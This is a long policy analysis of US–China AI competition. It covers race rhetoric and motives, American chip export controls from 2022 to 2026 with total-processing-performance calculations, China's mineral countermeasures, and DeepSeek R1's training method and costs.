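American hawks distrusted the offer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued that China accepts the benefits of international agreements and then uses its power to avoid enforcement, so new rules would mainly bind the United States. This is a good argument against promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against shared methods for testing models, which a country can use to protect itself even if others do not.

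Within weeks the State Council followed with the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through Chinese industry. The American plan may also have weakened advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that week had said the plan's opening line made their work very hard. This is only one person's remark, but it is direct evidence that American talk of a race had reached the Chinese debate about safety.

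### What drove them

Both governments wrote openly about military uses. The State Council wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Rivalry with China probably explains much of that increase, because the people requesting the money cited it. The rivalry cannot explain most of the spending on frontier models. Private American investors put $104 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2025, according to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. That is 58 times the Pentagon's request for all of 2024.

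Economic growth is the best-documented Chinese motive. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the most urgent aims of the AI+ Initiative are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. A government with these problems would want AI even if it had no foreign rival. The White House treated growth more as a contest, because it believed that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards.

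Each country also feared depending on the other, or on places the other might control. In early 2024 many Chinese companies were building on Meta's Llama models, and American chip controls had already given Beijing reason to worry about supply. Schmidt and Work worried that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. Much of the anxiety in both capitals was therefore about Taiwan.

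The evidence for prestige as a motive is weaker and mostly rhetorical. The 2017 plan linked AI to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". After DeepSeek's success, Li Qiang told officials that China finally had a model to be proud of, according to people familiar with the comment. American officials repeatedly refer to the space race. Such language helps win support for a policy, but it is hard to find a decision that either government would have made differently without it.

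Companies have gained from the talk of a race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to let developers train on copyrighted work. The argument appeals to both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

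The 2021 commission was open to the same suspicion, since several of its members came from technology companies. Two of them abstained on two chapters because of possible conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain*. Transformer's main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also paid for some of the research behind the chip controls and has close links with Anthropic.

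The claim that AI is a contest may be true even though the companies making it stand to benefit, and those companies disagree about what should follow from it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States can beat China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says the United States wins by selling its technology to the world.

Warnings that regulation would help China have not always worked. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it covered models according to their size and cost rather than their risk. Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws gave a similar warning about China in advertisements quoted by Lawfare, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year freeze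 from a budget bill.

### The case that the race is a Western story

In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the warning. Ó hÉigeartaigh's fullest statement on the subject is *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he thinks only one side has been promoting the AI race.

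Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the specific claim that the two countries are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work. People who believe this expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows and becomes permanent. He accepts that this could happen one day, but denies that China's government is organising itself around the idea. He argues that the race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to win investment and looser rules.

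Several kinds of evidence support him. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, and the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national target. Chinese developers who do want AGI have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a goal to race towards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence.

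In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that China is in several races at once: to make models efficient, to get people and companies to use AI, and to build it into physical things such as robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these choices to both government policy and the limits that Chinese developers face. A laboratory without enough advanced chips will work on efficiency whatever its government prefers, so its choices are weak evidence that China would not race to build the most capable models if it had the chips.

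In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained more from past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it. Germany had excellent scientists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and got more out of machinery. If AI works the same way, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than it seems. But Ding has also found that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory does not predict a Chinese victory. An interview from Harvard Kennedy School gives some reasons to think China may do better at spreading robots and industrial AI, which depends on local governments, manufacturers willing to try new machines, and a large home market.

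### The reply

Beijing's actions in the spring of 2024 are the strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Ten government agencies called one leading Chinese AI company in one month, urging it to work on home-grown models, the company told The Wall Street Journal. The government also relaxed regulations, provided funding and moved quickly to install more computing power. In February 2025 President Xi told technology executives to concentrate on AI, according to people familiar with the meeting. Chinese policy had stressed self-reliance well before that. A 2024 Communist Party resolution on reform aimed to remove the "chokepoints" where China depends on foreign technology.

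In its 2017 plan, China set out to lead the world in AI. One of the plan's research goals was for systems that combine people and machines to approach or exceed human intelligence in learning and reflection. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, written after the release of Kimi K3, Chan called AI a contest between nations for power and influence.

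The two sides agree on more than they seem to, because much of their disagreement is about the goal of the race. The calls of 2024 show that the Chinese government wanted China to have good models of its own, but not that it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

A secret AGI project would not appear in a published plan, but it would still need chips, so computing power is a better test than official language. Transformer found no concerted effort to centralise compute of the kind a state-led push for AGI would need. The Wall Street Journal, however, described a plan to link hundreds of data centres into a shared national pool by 2028. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working closely together, but scattered data centres are better suited to many smaller jobs. The pool therefore looks more like a public utility for companies and universities than a single project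 to build AGI.

Washington's idea of victory had also changed by 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. By this definition, the two governments were competing with each other for customers and over standards, while American companies raced to build AGI.

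### Who acted first

A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and becomes true because people act on it. The dates make it possible to check each step.

In May 2016, a year before its better-known national AI plan, China issued a three-year AI programme. Its stated purpose was to support new businesses and economic growth, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, titled *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The Obama administration published a plan for AI research that October, so the State Council had some basis for writing in 2017 that developed countries were turning AI into national strategy. The American commission of 2021 then cited China's plans as a reason for American ones. Each government was responding to real interest in AI from the other.

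The idea of a race to AGI has a different origin. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. If the report is right, OpenAI was promoting a race to AGI years before either government adopted the idea.

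China first responded to ChatGPT with caution. In the months after its release, Beijing restricted deepfakes and introduced censorship rules for AI models, at one point requiring companies to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model to the public. In late 2023 the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. Chinese officials became convinced that developers needed more help, and the internet regulator began to loosen its rules on using computing power abroad. Pressure for home-grown models came in spring 2024.

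That order of events fits a self-fulfilling prophecy, but American policy was not the only cause. Chinese executives were lobbying for looser rules for commercial reasons, and officials could see that American models were improving quickly. How much this harmed safety is also uncertain. Much of what the regulators relaxed was control over models' output, and a model that passes a political test can still help someone build a weapon.

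American officials sometimes justified a policy by citing events that happened after they had chosen it. On 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right, but the Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their platform the previous July.

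The prophecy therefore came true only in part. China wanted to lead in AI and had identified its dependence on foreign chips well before the American controls. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent for Beijing and made it more willing to relax its rules. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may yet feel compelled to race for superintelligence if the American story takes hold. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore, which is far more tentative than the targets with deadlines that China set in 2017.

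## American limits on chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China. Officials have revised the rules nearly every year since, often because companies found legal ways around them. Rivalry between the two states played a larger part in these limits than in anything else covered so far. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, would have kept selling to China if the US government had let it.

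### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the official reasons for the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. It also cited the 2030 goal in China's 2017 plan.

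An exporter must apply for a licence for any chip that reaches the limits in the rule. The bureau reviews most applications with a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. The foreign direct product rule can extend the same requirement to chips made abroad with American software, technology or equipment. Without it, the limits would have had little effect, because Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan.

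The bureau also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, since China could otherwise have replaced the missing chips with its own. Americans needed a licence even to help a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips. The bureau said this was because China deliberately merges civilian and military industry, which makes it hard for a supplier to know what the chips are for.

A chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The exchange speed matters in training, when thousands of chips constantly swap intermediate results. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number the chip works on. Many chips do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so their score is the same either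 way. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

### Nvidia's chips and the formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Data sheets usually count each of these steps as two operations already, so a calculation that starts from a data sheet should leave out the 2. Nvidia also tends to advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because the chip skips some of the zeros. The bureau uses the ordinary, "dense" speed. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion sparse operations per second at 16 bits, so the figure to use is 989.5.

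- **A100:** 312 × 16 = 4,992
- **H100:** 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is only 4% above the threshold, and its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The bureau evidently set its limits to cover that chip and any more powerful ones.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 limits | Licence needed under 2023 limits |
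|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China. They calculate as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia permanently reduced their link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both calculation speed and link speed, so Nvidia could legally sell these two without one. A slower link slows training somewhat, but good engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s.

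### The revision of October 2023

A year later the bureau concluded that chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the link-speed test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, and kept the processing-score threshold of 4,800. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence on that score alone.

The bureau also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could buy many small chips in place of one large one. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres is far below the 4,800 threshold, but eight of them would match an H100. Its density is 8, so it falls under the strictest controls, which apply to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

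The bureau created a second category for weaker data-centre chips, which exporters could sell to China after giving notice and waiting 25 days for objections. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fell just outside both parts of the category, so Nvidia could sell it without giving notice.

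The H20 was also more useful than its score suggests. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but it reads memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. Post-training also depends on this kind of work, because the model generates many attempts at each task. As developers moved more of their compute to post-training, limiting processing power alone therefore did less to limit progress.

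The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. By 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of another rule had left it unclear whether overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies were still covered, so the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that they were.

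### A worldwide rule and its withdrawal

In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports that China needed to make its own AI chips. The new controls covered high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor) and more types of chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names buyers who need a special licence, as *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports.

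Chinese companies could also have chips made abroad. In 2024 analysts found parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in AI processors from Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. An intermediary had apparently placed the orders. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for companies that make or package chips for others.

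The same week, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with three groups of countries:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive unlimited numbers.
- China and other countries under an American arms embargo would face a presumption of denial.
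- Everyone else would share out national allowances.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the default allowance for a country in the last group at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double the allowance by making security commitments to Washington. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

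One aim of the rule was to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through data centres in other countries, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes. But to do this, it would have treated friendly countries such as India and Poland as second-tier partners. The Trump administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and a replacement took 18 months.

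### From refusal to case-by-case licences

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the limits by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on unsold stock and cancelled commitments. That summer the administration reversed its decision, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for a 25% share.

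The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence for China, but the bureau now reviews applications case by case. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 threshold. The new TPP limit is slightly above the 20,919 of AMD's MI325X and well below the B200, a newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 36,000.

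The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like India by default.

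Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in its *News and Updates* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem". This is the commercial case for exports, since Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their software for them. The argument is hard to reconcile with the reasons the bureau gave for restricting sales in 2022 and 2023. If the H100 was too useful for designing weapons, so is the H200, which has the same processing power and more memory.

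The administration was stricter about equipment. In August 2025 the bureau ended an arrangement that let a few foreign companies with chip factories in China import American tools without a licence. It said it would still let them run their existing factories, but not expand or modernise them.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can still rent one in a data centre abroad. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was one of the largest customers of the American cloud company Oracle. He also estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought that much of this capacity, though not all, was for Chinese customers.

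Lawyers generally thought such rentals were legal. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and most companies took this to mean the buyer of the chips rather than someone renting time on them. On 16 November 2026 the bureau published a rule covering rentals. Under it, a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

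National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold. If a Chinese company rented 757 and got 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would then take more than 50 years. Kimi K2 Thinking took less than a hundredth as much compute, so the same chips could complete a run of that size in little more than six months. The threshold therefore rules out the largest training runs but still allows the smaller, more efficient ones that Chinese laboratories have become good at.

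Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to say who owns the companies that use it, the bureau presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. The bureau now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

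The new control exempts computing power used only to recommend products or videos if the company files a report, which should help ByteDance. It applies to foreign data centres, so it does not cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States. A Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly for safety needs the same licence as one that does not test at all.

The bureau also says its 2023 rule has always covered rentals, at least where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves. This is harsh, since the bureau had let the rental business grow openly for three years.

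### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. American companies also had far more private money to spend on chips, so the controls did not cause all of this gap. The figure for China probably leaves out much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what their developers can use.

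Smugglers also bring an unknown number of AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had been smuggled in the previous year, with 140,000 as its central figure. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

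Chipmaking equipment has also gotten past the controls. In February 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million worth of chipmaking machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this was the maximum penalty the law allowed.

China's own output of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. By outside estimates, the best Ascend then on sale had a TPP of about 12,500, so 200,000 of them would equal roughly 158,000 H100s, which is close to the central estimate for one year's smuggling. Some of those Ascends contained parts that TSMC had made before it discovered who the real customer was. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective. Huawei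 planned to make several times as many chips in 2026, but American limits on memory and equipment make rapid growth difficult.

Chinese developers have been fairly open about the shortage. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or to make their results seem more impressive. But their companies have also paid for years to use American chips in other countries, which suggests they did not have enough at home. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the November rule will hurt the companies that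 train their models on chips abroad.

### China's answer: minerals

China can also withhold things that other countries need. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, and refines about 90% of rare earths, a group of metals that go into strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. Its limits on these exports have often followed American chip rules within days:

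- **July 2023:** China announces licences for gallium and germanium, nine months after the first American chip rule.
- **October 2023:** It announces licences for some kinds of graphite three days after the American revision.
- **December 2024:** It bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after the American limits on memory and equipment.
- **April 2025:** It requires licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, in answer to Trump's tariffs.
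- **October 2025:** It announces much broader limits on rare earths, including foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese material.

China's October 2025 limits borrowed an American method by claiming authority over foreign-made goods that contain Chinese ingredients, much as the foreign direct product rule covers Taiwanese chips made with American tools. The limits came ten days after the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China's Commerce Ministry called that extension "extremely egregious", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

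China's restrictions on mineral exports pushed the United States to compromise. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its new limits for a year, and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklist until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The mineral restrictions had little direct effect on AI chips, which are mostly silicon, but they gave Beijing influence because carmakers and arms manufacturers could not easily replace magnets made from the minerals.

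Fear of Chinese retaliation may also have weakened enforcement. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat. Washington was still willing to publish the rule on rentals as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

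### Preserving a lead or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls think that China mainly lacks computing power, and that withholding it preserves an American lead. As they would predict, Chinese developers in late 2026 were short of chips, went to great lengths to get American ones, and remained behind at the frontier. But Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag is about the same as its average since 2023, so the controls have not produced a growing lead in models, despite the gap in new compute. Distillation and shared open weights have partly offset that gap.

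A steady lag could mean that China would have caught up without the controls, or that the controls made little difference and American companies stayed ahead because they spent more. Nobody can observe what China would have done with unlimited chips, so the lag alone cannot show which is true.

Critics, including Nvidia and the analyst Paul Triolo, think that the controls have given Chinese companies a protected market in which to replace American technology. As they would expect, there is good evidence that Chinese buyers are turning to domestic chips and that American influence over them is shrinking. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, but Beijing caused part of the fall by turning down chips that Chinese developers wanted, having decided that independence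 was worth some delay. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the Financial Times reported that by September it had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip.

China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the 2022 rule. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. In July 2022, three months before the rule, analysts at TechInsights reported that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips with a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process. The controls brought Huawei some customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they also made Huawei's chips harder to manufacture.

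The argument over selling the H200 to China depends on whether Huawei is limited more by demand or by production. If Huawei has trouble finding customers, each H200 sold in China takes business from it and slows its progress. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, an imported H200 simply adds to China's total computing power. Figures for 2025 suggest that production was the greater limit. If so, exports strengthen Chinese AI developers in the short run and do little to weaken Chinese chipmakers. This would change if China learned to make advanced chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, because Huawei would then need the customers that Nvidia was taking.

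## DeepSeek's R1 model and the growth of spending

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model nearly as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1. A week later American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, largely because investors thought such cheap models would reduce demand for chips. But spending rose, and four American companies expect their capital expenditure to exceed $700 billion in 2026, almost three times what they spent in 2024. Most of the evidence suggests that they are spending because of customers and commercial rivals rather than the race with China, which politicians often give as the reason. Rivalry between the two states had a clearer effect on China's public budgets.

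### How R1 works and what it could do

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind in September 2024 but did not publish the full steps or the training method. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained the model.

DeepSeek started from V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations with a known result and programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple program gave each answer a reward *r*. The training algorithm then compared the answers with one another:

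advantage = (*r* − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The usual earlier method needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well each answer would do. DeepSeek saved memory and computing time by doing without it.

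With this training alone, a first version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% to 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked its work more often. But it switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, so DeepSeek also trained the final R1 on readable examples and human preferences.

| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
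| High-school contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and software repair but answered far fewer factual questions correctly, and it could not use a search engine or a calculator. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, with higher reported scores. R1 therefore suggested that China was close behind the United States rather than ahead.

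### What the quoted training cost leaves out

The $5.6 million that news reports often gave as R1's training cost is the figure for V3, the model R1 was built on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pre-training accounted for 2.664 million of those chip-hours and took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

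DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. The company had run 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1, and had used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

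Some commentators doubted that V3 could have cost so little, but the arithmetic works. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

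This works out to 343 trillion operations per second per chip over the pre-training hours, or about 35% of the H800's top speed at 16 bits. Large training runs commonly reach that percentage. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas, close to what DeepSeek reported.

The figure is accurate for one successful training run on rented chips. DeepSeek wrote that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, chip analyst Dylan Patel's research firm, estimated soon after R1's release that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had spent more than $1 billion on servers.

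The saving over American models was also smaller than many people believed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. But Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, and Llama's chips were somewhat better. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that one of Anthropic's leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would narrow the gap further. He was arguing for chip controls at the time, so he had some reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

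### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% that day and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value. NBC DFW called it the biggest one-day loss for any American company. Shares in Oracle and the server makers Dell and Super Micro each fell by at least 8.7%.

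V3's training cost had been public for a month by then, so the app's popularity probably alarmed investors more than any new information about cost. Their reasoning was also incomplete, because a developer that needs a tenth as many chips for the same model can buy fewer, but it can also train a larger model or serve ten times as many users. Reasoning models also need more computing power for each answer because they write so many steps. Nvidia recovered and in July 2025 became the first public company worth $4 trillion.

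### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

On the day of the crash, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry (DW, *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, 2025). He also saw an advantage in cheaper AI. "So instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less," he told House Republicans, according to The Hill. Meyer (2025) thought that R1 had surprised the administration as much as it had surprised investors.

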